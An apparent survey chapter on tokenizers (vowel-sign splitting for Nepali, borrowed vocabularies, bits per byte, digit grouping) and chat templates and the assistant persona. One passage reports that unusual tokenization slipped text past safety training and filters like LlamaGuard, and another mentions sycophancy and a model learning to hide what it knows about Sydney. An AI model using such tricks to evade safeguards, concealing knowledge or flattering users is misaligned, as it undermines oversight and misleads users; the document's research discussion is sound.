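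Both rules cut English text into the same chunks, but the correction still increases the number of tokens English needs, because whole Nepali words take up places in the vocabulary that English words could have filled. English text needed 0.25% more tokens when Nepali made up 5% of the training text and 11% more when it made up 95%. Nepali would make up far less than half of a general-purpose tokenizer's training text, so the correction would probably help Nepali less, and hurt English less, than it did for the pairs in the table.

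The rule affected all 17 abugidas that Regmi and colleagues checked. It multiplied the number of chunks by 1.47 in Tibetan, 4.09 in Nepali and 9.02 in Thai. The Thai figure exaggerates the practical difference, because Thai writers don't put spaces between words and the corrected rule leaves whole phrases in one chunk. Scripts such as Latin, Cyrillic and Chinese were unaffected. Writers of Arabic and Hebrew usually omit vowel marks, but the number of chunks rose more than sixfold in sample sentences that included them.

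### Does the correction make a better model?

Using fewer tokens makes a model cheaper to run and lets more text fit into its input, but the model may not predict text better. To test whether it does, Regmi and colleagues trained three models of 268 million weights on Nepali and English. They measured *bits per byte*, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower values are better, and they can be compared across tokenizers.

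| Rule | Training tokens | Nepali bits per byte | English bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| Letters only, trained for longer | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

With equal computing power, the corrected rule lowered bits per byte by 4.43% in Nepali, partly because its longer tokens let the model train on more text. The third model removes this advantage by training on as much text as the second, using 59% more computing power. It still did slightly worse than the second in Nepali, but better in English.

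The last comparison is weak. Regmi and colleagues ran each condition once and concede that the 0.65% gap is too small to rely on. They argue that only its direction matters, given the third model's extra computing power. But chance could also reverse the direction of a gap this small. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, found that repeat runs of a similar experiment differed by up to about 0.003 bits per byte, slightly more than the 0.0026 difference between these two models. The 4.43% improvement is several times larger and harder to attribute to chance.

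### How the rule spread

To find out how common the rule is, Regmi and colleagues examined 3,479 popular repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They could classify 1,345 text-generation repositories. Of these, 63.3% used a letters-only rule, and those repositories accounted for 72.5% of the group's downloads over 30 days. Many repositories are modified copies of the same model, but the share is still 52.9% when each distinct tokenizer is counted once. A letters-only rule was no less common among models labelled for an affected language, where 67.9% of 78 repositories used one.

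One reason is a default setting in Hugging Face's tokenizer library. The library's ByteLevel component applies GPT-2's rule unless the developer sets the option `use_regex` to false. Tokenizer files usually omit the option, so a developer can adopt the rule without having seen it.

The default can't explain most cases, however. Among the most common patterns in the census, 325 repositories have GPT-2's original rule, while 756 have variants of a longer rule OpenAI wrote for GPT-4. ByteLevel doesn't supply the longer rule, so somebody must have put it into the tokenizer file or copied a file that contained it.

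Programmers also copied GPT-2's code directly. An OpenAI programmer had left the comment "Should haved added re.IGNORECASE" above the rule, noting that the rule misses contractions in capital letters. The same comment, including the misspelling, appears in the LiBai library, in code from the chip company Cerebras and in a repository hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The shared misspelling suggests copying because several teams could have independently defined a word as a run of letters, but they are unlikely to have all made the same typing error.

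OpenAI fixed the handling of capital letters in GPT-4's rule but still left out combining marks. The new rule allows one non-letter character before a run of letters, so a vowel sign can attach to the consonant after it. नेपाली now becomes four chunks instead of six, though the signs are joined to the wrong consonants. This is why Llama 3, which uses GPT-4's version of the rule, needs only 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, below the minimum of 4.67 possible under GPT-2's rule.

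The census counts models that have the rule, whether or not it harms them. A model that handles only English, for example, loses nothing. Regmi and colleagues also examined a changing list at only one point in time, left out repositories that require permission to open, and could not include models that companies offer only through their own services.

### The correction in GPT-4o

OpenAI added combining marks to the definition of a word in the tokenizer for GPT-4o, released in 2024. In the same year, as Chaudhary notes, a user reported the fault on the public page of OpenAI's tokenizer library and proposed a similar change. Chaudhary compared 24 distinct tokenizers by dividing the number of tokens they need for Nepali sentences by the number they need for the same sentences in English:

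| Tokenizer | Marks count as part of a word | Nepali tokens per English token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 4.76 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.61 |
| Llama 3 | No | 2.58 |
| Llama 4 | Yes | 1.83 |
| Qwen3 | No | 4.42 |
| Qwen3.5 | Yes | 2.20 |
| GLM-5.3 | No | 4.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 2.97 |

The vocabularies of GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 are also much larger than those of their predecessors, so the new rule doesn't account for all of the improvement. The rule also isn't enough by itself, since DeepSeek-V3 has it but still does worse than Llama 3. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Devanagari in DeepSeek-V3's training text.

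Other developers' reasons for keeping the old rule are less clear. Those who work mainly in English would not notice the fault, and those who work in Nepali may mistake it for a shortage of data. Some developers reuse an entire older tokenizer. Phi-4, OLMo 2 and Granite 4.1, for example, have tokenizers that match GPT-4's. GLM's developer revised its tokenizer, giving GLM-5.3 a larger vocabulary than GLM-4.5, but kept the letters-only rule. This looks more like oversight or indifference than a considered choice, though the files alone don't show the reason.

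Switching also takes real work for a model that already exists. Chaudhary corrected the rule in the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 without affecting ordinary English text. The correction alone did not help Nepali, because the existing merges could build only the old fragments. After Chaudhary also added 32,000 new merges, Nepali needed about as many tokens as English. With the same number of new merges under the old rule, Nepali still needed about 2.2 times as many tokens as English, almost exactly the floor. Ten tokenizers that other researchers had extended for languages such as Tamil and Burmese also stopped within 4% of their floors.

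Chaudhary then trained two small models further, on 1 GB of Nepali and 1 GB of English text, and measured bits per byte in Nepali:

| Tokenizer | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.471 | 0.501 |
| New merges, old rule | 0.483 | 0.561 |
| New merges, corrected rule | 0.509 | 0.570 |

The original tokenizer did best on both models, contrary to Chaudhary's prediction. The corrected one was at a disadvantage because it packed the same text into fewer tokens and so trained for fewer steps. When Chaudhary gave it as many steps as the version with new merges and the old rule, it did better than that version on Qwen but not on Llama, and still did worse than the original on both.

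These results don't show that the corrected rule is worse in the long run. A model has to learn how to use new tokens, and these models trained on fewer than 0.6 billion tokens in all. Chaudhary cites an earlier experiment with computer code in which a model needed about 50 billion tokens to recover from a change of tokenizer.

Software can also restore the old rule by accident. In recent versions of Hugging Face's library, the standard component for loading Qwen tokenizers uses a letters-only rule written into the library instead of the rule in the tokenizer's file. A developer who corrects the file and loads it in the usual way therefore gets the old behaviour without warning.

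### What the five tests show

Splitting text into chunks before BPE is useful, but GPT-2's method is not the best available, even for English. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, learned the first 160,000 merges inside single-word chunks, then let further merges cross spaces. Their tokenizer needed 14% fewer tokens for English than a word-only tokenizer of the same size, but 15% more for Khmer, which is written without spaces. Shrestha and Pradhan (2026), in *Preserving Morphemes*, also split text first for their Nepali tokenizer, using a GPT-2-style rule changed so that marks stay with their consonants.

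The exclusion of vowel signs does much worse on the tests. Comparing it with random rules would be uninformative, but the test of small changes has a clear result. Adding one category of characters to the rule cuts the number of Nepali tokens by two thirds, and developers have made this change.

If only English matters, the old rule is very slightly better, because it leaves English more of the vocabulary it shares with other languages. Token counts can mislead. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, gave languages with little training data a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer, and the resulting models predicted those languages worse. The improvement in bits per byte is therefore better evidence for the correction than the fall in token counts, although it comes from single runs of one small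 model.

The historical evidence suggests the rule was an accident. A definition of a word that was adequate for English spread through copied code and a library default, and OpenAI corrected its handling of English capitals one tokenizer before it corrected its handling of vowel signs. Changing the rule helped in a model trained from scratch, but it made existing models' Nepali predictions worse, at least after brief training. The exclusion of vowel signs is therefore hard to remove from a finished model, but developers can drop it when they train a new one, as the developers of Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 did.

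## Tokenizers borrowed from earlier models

Many developers copy a whole tokenizer, including its splitting rule, merges and numbered vocabulary. This saves them the work of building one, but the vocabulary reflects text that somebody else collected for another model, sometimes years earlier.

### Copies and near-copies

Meta used GPT-2's tokenizer unchanged for its OPT models. EleutherAI's Pythia models and MosaicML's MPT-7B-8k both use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) list these cases and observe that developers often treat tokenizer design as an afterthought.

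In other cases, the tokenizer files show the borrowing. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared other tokenizers with GPT-4's by checking how many tokens the vocabularies share, whether shared tokens have the same numbers, and whether both tokenizers split a given string in the same places. Shared tokens are weak evidence of borrowing, since any vocabulary built from English text will contain "the" and "ing". Matching numbers are better evidence, because BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and a different training text would produce a different order. All 100,256 ordinary tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary have the same numbers in StableLM-2, a model from a British developer.

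| Tokenizer | Developer's country | American words cut exactly as GPT-4 cuts them | News passages cut exactly as GPT-4 cuts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 | UK | 100% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | US | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | US | 74.9% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 67.0% | 47.8% |
| Mistral Small | France | 65.5% | 26.5% |
| Falcon3 | UAE | 58.6% | 11.9% |
| Velvet | Italy | 20.6% | 20.2% |

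A passage counts as a match only if both tokenizers split it in exactly the same places. StableLM-2 matches GPT-4 on every word in the word list but differs on about one news passage in five. It probably handles numbers and punctuation differently, since news is full of them and the word list is ordinary vocabulary. Llama 3.3 has about 28,000 more tokens than GPT-4 but still splits almost everything in the same places. The low match rates for GPT-4o show that OpenAI replaced its old tokenizer rather than just adding to it.

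### American spelling

Nayeem and Rafiei wanted to know why language models write American English by default. They counted the tokens in 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "traveler" and "traveller". GPT-4's tokenizer uses an average of 2.73 tokens for the American spellings and 2.86 for the British ones, or 4.8% more. StableLM-2 has the same averages, so its British developer adopted a slight preference for American spelling along with the tokenizer.

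A tokenizer can have the same bias toward American spellings without being copied from an earlier model. British spellings took 4.9% more tokens in Falcon3, 3.3% more in DeepSeek-V3 and 2.9% more in Mistral Small, which all have their own vocabularies. Only Velvet showed no significant difference. The likely cause is the training text, since American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the cases in six large collections that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. British spellings also tend to be a letter longer, which would raise their token count even in a tokenizer built from balanced text.

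A new tokenizer wouldn't remove the models' bias toward American English either. When Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences with equal numbers of tokens, all ten models they tested still assigned the British version a lower probability.

### Training the alternatives

Judging a borrowed tokenizer requires knowing how well the same model would have done with a different one. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, all taken from existing models. Each model has about a billion weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens, and was trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. A token shared by several vocabularies started with the same random values in each model that used it, which reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

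The researchers then asked the models easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, and repeated the questions with typos, missing accents, romanised spelling or unusual formatting. The table shows half of the tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Plain questions answered correctly | Relative fall on altered questions | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 151,646 | 88% | 26% | 411 GB |
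| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 87% | 26% | 452 GB |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 86% | 22% | 477 GB |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 85% | 24% | 467 GB |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 84% | 25% | 264 GB |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 80% | 22% | 100 GB |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76% | 17% | 216 GB |

GPT-2's tokenizer ranks in the middle on both measures, although OpenAI built it for English and four of the five languages tested are not English. Scores on the plain questions understate the differences between models, because Altıntaş and colleagues kept only questions that most of the models could answer. The models also trained on different amounts of text, since a tokenizer that fits more text into each token covers more text with the same number of tokens.

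Altıntaş and colleagues emphasise the robustness of TokenMonster, a little-used English tokenizer designed to give a word the same tokens regardless of capitals and spaces. But its model started from a lower accuracy than Qwen3's. A relative fall of 17% from 76% leaves TokenMonster's model with about 63% of altered questions correct, while a 26% fall from 88% leaves Qwen3's with about 65%. These estimates are rough because the averages cover different mixes of questions, but they suggest that TokenMonster's model loses less accuracy without being more accurate on altered questions.

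Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested the same 14 models on a wider set of tasks in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. The best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average across the five languages, and by as much as 46 points on a single test. Models with larger vocabularies tended to do better, but the correlation was statistically significant only for Italian, and three tokenizers with about 256,000 entries were scattered through the ranking.

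Across 159 models from three collections, none of 29 measurements of the tokenizer alone reliably predicted test scores. Without training models on both, a developer therefore can't easily tell whether a borrowed tokenizer is worse than a new one would be. This makes borrowing a reasonable choice for a team with little money.

Existing tokenizers differ in many ways at once. To separate the causes, Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, built 44 tokenizers with vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, varying the algorithm, the splitting rule and the text from which each learned its vocabulary. Meister trained a model of 1.27 billion weights with each of them, and with the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo for reference. Meister and colleagues expanded this to 123 models and 54 tokenizers and measured bits per byte separately in 31 languages. Some of their tokenizers differ from a common starting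 point, a BPE tokenizer with GPT-4o's splitting rule and multilingual training text, in a single choice:

| Change | Effect on average bits per byte (higher is worse) |
|---|---|
| Learn the vocabulary from English text only | +0.0386 |
| Use the UnigramLM algorithm instead of BPE | +0.0323 |
| Let tokens cross spaces (SuperBPE) | +0.0130 |
| Keep every punctuation mark separate | +0.0048 |
| Group digits from the right | +0.0030 |
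| Use GPT-2's splitting rule | −0.0018 |

Differences below about 0.0034 are within the variation between repeat runs, so the last two changes had no measurable effect. The UnigramLM result is also uncertain, because the software used is known to perform worse than the original version. Learning the vocabulary from English alone did the clearest harm, making predictions worse in nearly every language. A developer who borrows an English vocabulary for a multilingual model inherits this problem, whatever the splitting rule.

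The result for GPT-2's rule seems to conflict with the harm to Nepali described above, but harm to a few languages could easily go unnoticed in an average over 31. Only four of them (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai) use scripts that the rule breaks up. If the rule raised bits per byte for each of these by about 0.018, as it did for Nepali in the experiment by Regmi and colleagues, the average would rise by only 0.0023.

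No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. The tokenizer with the best average was still a good compromise, because it ranked in the top 11 in each of the ten languages with the least training text, where the choice of tokenizer matters most.

### Grouping digits

GPT-2's rule keeps a run of digits together and lets BPE decide which numbers become tokens, so one four-digit number may be a single token and the next may be two. GPT-4's rule cuts digits into groups of three, starting from the left, and Llama 3's does the same. This is awkward for arithmetic, as the sum 1337 + 28415 = 29752 shows:

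| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 133·7 | 284·15 | 297·52 |
| From the right | 1·337 | 28·415 | 29·752 |
| Single digits | 1·3·3·7 | 2·8·4·1·5 | 2·9·7·5·2 |

In the first row, 133 stands for 133 tens but 284 stands for 284 hundreds, so a model can't add the matching groups. In the second row it can, because 337 + 415 = 752 and 1 + 28 = 29. Single-digit tokens don't line up from the left either, but each one stands for only one digit.

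Meister cites experiments by Singh and Strouse (2024) in which changing only how a model's tokenizer handled digits changed accuracy on mathematical tasks by about 20%. In the table above, however, grouping digits from the right made no measurable difference to bits per byte. These results are compatible because ordinary text contains few sums, so a model can improve a great deal at arithmetic without predicting text noticeably better. Altıntaş and colleagues also note that grouping by thousands is less natural for dates.

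In Meister's experiments, models whose tokenizers grouped digits by place value tended to score lower on a test of English grammar, but the digit grouping probably didn't cause the lower scores. The five UnigramLM tokenizers all scored poorly on digit grouping, and their models happened to have some of the best grammar scores.

Developers have changed how the rule splits numbers while copying the rest. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, Qwen3 uses GPT-4's rule except that it splits numbers into single digits, and Mistral's Tekken tokenizer makes the same change to GPT-4o's rule. Qwen's developer therefore either edited the rule or chose an edited version, but kept the exclusion of vowel signs.

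### Tokens the new model hardly ever sees

A model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token, and learns what the token means mainly from where it occurs in training. Suppose the text used to build an old vocabulary contained one username thousands of times, enough for the username to become a single token. A new model reuses the vocabulary, but its developer has filtered the pages with that username out of the training data. The token's embedding stays close to its random starting values, so if a user types the name, the model receives something close to noise.

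Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Land and Bartolo (2024) on such *under-trained tokens* and suggest that checking a tokenizer could find them before they cause unwanted behaviour. The wasted space is a smaller problem, because each token in Meister's models takes up about 4,600 weights, so a thousand useless tokens would waste less than 0.4% of the model.

A new vocabulary can have the same fault if it doesn't suit the model's training text. This may be why giving more vocabulary to languages with little text backfired for Meister and colleagues. In one of their tokenizers, Tamil received the largest share, and its bits per byte rose by 0.267, more than in any other language. They suspect the model saw too little Tamil to learn the extra tokens. The rise was about half as large when they trained on a bigger collection without repeating documents, which fits that explanation.

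A borrowed vocabulary can also lack something the new model needs. The tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly braces, and Altıntaş and colleagues say this makes T5 models poorly suited to many programming languages. Meister accidentally produced a similar fault in three tokenizers trained on English text. They lacked 32 of the 256 possible bytes, including the left brace, because the training software had added only the bytes it found in its sample.

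### What bits per byte rewards

The missing bytes improved the models' scores. One of these tokenizers silently deleted the characters it couldn't represent, so its model was never scored on them. The model reached 0.371 bits per byte on computer code, compared with 0.399 with a repaired tokenizer.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that bits per byte is not neutral even between tokenizers without such faults. The measure is a product:

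bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. With V tokens, each one then costs log₂ V bits. A larger vocabulary raises this cost but also packs more text into each token, and the two effects don't cancel. Some made-up but plausible figures show why:

| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
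|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 1 | 8.00 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 5 | 4.00 |

Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored best on real English text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Letting tokens extend across spaces also improved the untrained score, lowering it by 0.88 in a comparison of two English tokenizers with 200,000 entries each.

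They prove that no measure can avoid the problem entirely, because none can meet three desirable conditions at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte fails the third condition.

Their proof doesn't establish how much of the head start remains after training, and other results suggest that little does. SuperBPE tokenizers have a large advantage in untrained models, but switching to SuperBPE made bits per byte slightly worse in Meister and colleagues' trained models. The corrected splitting rule cuts the number of Nepali tokens to a third, so an untrained model's score would also fall to a third, but after training the difference was about 4%.

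A more serious objection is that bits per byte is only weakly linked to practical ability. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that Meister had trained with 85 tokenizers, more than the 46 in the original paper. Bits per byte correlated most strongly with scores on school mathematics problems, at −0.30, and almost not at all with scores on English grammar. Noise in the scores would weaken any correlation, but the grammar test was the least noisy of the four.

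Part of the reason is that accuracy on a multiple-choice test reflects only some of what bits per byte measures. To predict a correct answer such as "breathing mask", a model must assign high probability to the listed options rather than to other replies, and then assign more to the right option than to the others. Accuracy depends only on how the options compare with each other. In 49 trained models, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that changing the tokenizer mostly affected the total probability assigned to the listed options.

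A tokenizer's rank depends on the measure used to judge it, just as the genetic code's rank depends on the cost function. This also reconciles two findings about predicting a tokenizer's quality in advance. In 89% of cases, Meister and colleagues correctly predicted which of two tokenizers would give lower average bits per byte, using only measurements of the tokenizers in each language. Lopardo and colleagues found no such measurement that reliably predicted test scores.

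### Replacing a tokenizer

Developers often change tokenizers when they start a new model. Meta used GPT-2's tokenizer in OPT, one with 32,000 entries in Llama 2, what appears to be an extension of GPT-4's in Llama 3, and a larger one with the corrected splitting rule in Llama 4. Google expanded its vocabulary from 32,000 entries in T5 to 256,000 in the multilingual mT5. The new tokenizer may itself be borrowed, as when Microsoft moved from one with 32,064 entries in Phi-3 to one that matches GPT-4's in Phi-4.

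Anthropic may also have changed its tokenizer. Meister and colleagues inferred the splitting rule of Claude's tokenizer by probing it, but later probing gave a different rule, in which combining marks belong to words. The difference could also mean that the first reconstruction was inaccurate.

Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is much harder. A developer can keep the embeddings of tokens that appear in both the old and new vocabularies, but the model has to learn the rest, and brief training was not enough for that in Chaudhary's experiments.

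Models can handle text that is split into tokens in unfamiliar ways, as long as the tokens themselves are familiar. Geh and colleagues (2025), cited by Altıntaş and colleagues, split ordinary text in unusual ways. The models still understood the text, but it got past their safety training and separate safety filters such as LlamaGuard. A model's knowledge may therefore survive a change in tokenization better than its safety training does, and a developer who changes the tokenization would need to repeat the safety tests.

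A new model distilled only from an old model's text doesn't need the same tokenizer, but one that learns from the old model's full probabilities often does. Phan and colleagues (2025) devised a way to calculate a token-based model's probabilities one byte at a time, which in principle gives two models with different tokenizers a common unit for comparison.

A developer can also do without a learned vocabulary and have the model read single bytes, as ByT5 does. The main drawback is that the same text takes more tokens. Across the five languages that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, ByT5's tokenizer used 5.8 tokens per word, while the most compact tokenizer used 1.5. The model trained with ByT5's tokenizer therefore read only 100 GB of text within the shared budget, less than a quarter of what most of the others read, which may partly explain its lower accuracy on plain questions. It handled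 spelling errors unusually well because a typo changes only a byte or two of a word. Newer designs learn to group bytes into longer units during training, which could shorten the sequences, but they require a different model architecture.

Splitting text into bytes also favors some languages over others. In UTF-8, the standard encoding of Unicode, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Bengali letter takes three. In parallel translations that Meister and colleagues used, the average sentence takes 159 bytes in German and 356 in Bengali. Because of this 1992 encoding, a model that reads single bytes would need more than twice as many steps for the Bengali text as for the German.

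## Chat templates and the roles of system, user and assistant

A chat model only continues a single string of text. Before each reply, software joins the instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into one string, and adds markers to show who wrote each part. The rules for doing this make up the model's *chat template*. Developers have to choose a template before post-training begins because, as Lambert explains, every stage of post-training relies on it.

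### One question in three formats

Suppose an application tells a model to use a friendly tone, and a user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The table describes the resulting string, from top to bottom, in three formats. OpenAI published ChatML in 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the most widely used template. *Tokenization Gotchas* prints the format of Meta's Llama 2. Harmony comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models whose weights anyone can download.

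| Part of the string | ChatML | Llama 2 | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | start marker, the word "system", line break | beginning-of-text marker, the letters INST in square brackets, the letters SYS in double angle brackets, line break | start marker, the word "developer", a marker that opens the content, the heading "Instructions" |
| Instruction | Use a friendly tone. | Use a friendly tone. | Use a friendly tone. |
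| Join | end marker, line break, start marker, the word "user", line break | line break, closing SYS tag, blank line | end marker, start marker, the word "user", a marker that opens the content |
| Question | What is the weather like in SF? | What is the weather like in SF? | What is the weather like in SF? |
| Ending | end marker, line break, start marker, the word "assistant", line break | closing INST tag | end marker, start marker, the word "assistant" |

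Each string stops where the reply should begin, so the most probable continuation is an answer. The Harmony string also has an earlier message telling the model that it is ChatGPT, what the date is and how long to reason.

Developers can spell the markers almost any way they like. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five models from five developers, and no two are the same. DeepSeek-7B-Chat has no special markers around its turns, only the words "User" and "Assistant" with colons. ChatML and Harmony reserve single tokens for their markers, which is useful because software can refuse to produce those tokens from anything a user types. Llama 2's tags are ordinary characters, so a user can type a convincing imitation.

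All these formats divide the text into turns and distinguish the user from the model. Most also have a place for the application's instructions, though Llama 2 puts them inside the user's first turn. The names of the roles vary more than the roles themselves. Google's Gemma 3 labels the model's turns "model", and Llama 2 doesn't name the user or the model at all.

### Where the assistant came from

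A base model has no particular character. The simplest way to get answers from one is to write the start of a conversation in which somebody answers questions well, and let the model continue it. Anthropic's researchers did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed 14 invented conversations between a "Human" and a helpful, honest and harmless "Assistant" before the user's question, and said they had written these in an ad hoc way. In one, the human asks about Bangladesh's general election of June 1996, and the assistant suggests Google or Wikipedia because its memory is hazy.

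The researchers then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the 14 conversations as it had produced with them. This is distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher has the prompt. This training moved the improvised character from the prompt into the weights. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training still works by refining one of the many characters a base model can simulate. They say the standard labels at Anthropic are still "Human" and "Assistant", more than four years after the first prompt.

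OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and documented ChatML the following March, with "system" as a third role for the application's instructions. According to *Chat Templates*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI announced five months later that it would stop documenting changes to the format. By then ChatML had largely become the default for open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 still uses it, as does SmolLM3, a small model that Hugging Face teaches in its *smol course*. Developers could copy ChatML because OpenAI had published it, so its spread is weak evidence that it was better than the formats that companies kept secret.

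Applications rarely deal with the markers. They send the provider a list of messages, each with a role and some text, and the provider's software turns the list into the string. Other companies have largely copied OpenAI's format for the list, so an application can often switch providers with few changes. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *Chat Templates* recalled that after ChatGPT became popular, much of the company's own code came to depend on the idea of chat messages.

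The assistant role itself is harder to trace to a single origin. A dialogue is an obvious way to get answers from a text predictor, so OpenAI's engineers could have arrived at it without Anthropic's prompt. The shared message format is much better evidence of copying, because providers had a commercial reason to match it.

### An unfinished character

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the assistant began as a badly underspecified fictional character. When researchers wrote the first prompts, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained no record of how one behaves. A few sample conversations could establish that the character was helpful, but not what it cared about or why it was helping, so the model had to fill in the rest. People then wrote about the resulting chatbots, and later models learned from that text what an AI assistant is like.

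In a comment under *the void*, nostalgebraist suggests that most, perhaps all, of the assistant's noticeable traits came either from choices people made early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or from models filling in details that nobody had specified. Even the assistant's description of itself as an AI was a choice, though nostalgebraist thinks it was probably the right one, for the sake of honesty.

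Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that text about dangerous AI does much to make later models dangerous. Hubinger imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad, and argued that more text about dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, but post-training shifts them vastly more. Another commenter objected that many different characters could behave equally well during post-training. If so, post-training wouldn't favor any one of them, and which one the model ends up with may depend on the text it was trained on earlier.

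The writer janus took a position between these two, arguing that earlier chatbots influence new models more than any particular discussion of AI does, and that post-training can redirect that influence but not easily erase it. janus gave the hypothetical example of a developer who punishes every mention of Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. This may only teach the model to hide what it has learned about Sydney.

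Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave, which leaves less for a model to fill in. Richard Ngo doubted that the problem is unique to AI, and argued that people also start with vague identities, such as "I'm polite", and work out what they mean over time. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) makes a similar point about the characters people adopt in different company. These comparisons make the assistant's origin less strange, but a few researchers still chose its starting point.

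The debate has the most data on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. One participant in the discussion of *the void* blamed reinforcement learning. Another cited studies in which models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning and became only slightly more so during it. A third replied that developers had since begun to train much harder on users' approval, and that OpenAI had effectively confirmed that reinforcement learning caused one notorious episode. A trait can therefore look like part of the original character even when much of its strength comes from recent training.

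### What a different template does to a finished model

Small errors in applying a template are easy to make and hard to see. *Tokenization Gotchas* describes training software that put a line break before each start marker and a server whose tokenizer silently dropped it. In another case, two programs produced Llama 2 strings that differed only by a space, which changed the token for the first square bracket. In both cases, the model would receive a different token sequence in use than in training.

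Developers commonly warn that a wrong template makes a model much worse. The measurements are less consistent:

| Model and test | Own template | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, benchmark accuracy | 53.1% | 46.3% (no template) |
| Gemma 3, eight varied tasks | 0.21 | 0.31 (Alpaca format) |
| Gemma 3, 19 tasks scored by overlap with a reference answer | 0.35 | 0.34 (Alpaca format) |

The Llama 2 figures come from *Chat Templates* and the Gemma figures from *CaLLM* (2026), which compares Gemma's native format with that of Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford model that put plain headings above the instruction and the response. The native format did worst on tasks that need a tightly structured answer, such as completing code. A chat format may lead the model to reply conversationally when the scoring program is designed to take only the answer.

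*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the native template lowered mathematics accuracy in all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. Each model answered 200 questions, with the same worked example in the prompt with and without the template. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) compares native templates with plain text on four post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On all three kinds of task, the template's effect differed between versions by more than chance would explain.

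In the same work, Meta's post-trained model scored 91.0 on one kind of task in plain text, without its native markers, while the base model scored 0.4. What the post-trained model learned in post-training clearly carried over to plain text.

Templates affect the variety of a model's answers as well as their quality. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes asking each model 50 times for a metaphor about time. With the template, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. *The Price of Format* (2025) also found less variety with a full template. Answer quality was higher with the full template than with very simple prompts, and higher still with instructions in ordinary language and no template. The quality test generated 32 answers to each of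 805 questions and kept the one that a reward model preferred, which should favour prompts that produce varied answers.

The role assigned to a text also affects how models treat it, regardless of how the template marks that role. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed an identical passage under different roles and asked models to check it. The role changed how often they flagged an error, even across model families with quite different markers. Developers who renamed or merged roles in a finished model would therefore risk changing its behaviour, even if the wording of the conversation stayed the same.

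These experiments all change the template of a finished model, so they mix the quality of the new format with the model's unfamiliarity with it and can't show which format is best to train with. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on the same conversations in two formats, then test each copy in both. Comparing the copies in their own formats would measure the quality of the formats, and each copy's drop in performance in the other format would measure the effect of a mismatch.

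### QWERTY and the economics of lock-in

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether a market can get stuck with an inferior standard. Paul David's main example, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), was the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers arranged the keys partly to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Later machines didn't have this problem, but typists had already learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. David thought the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was faster, and cited US Navy experiments in which the gain soon repaid the cost of retraining.

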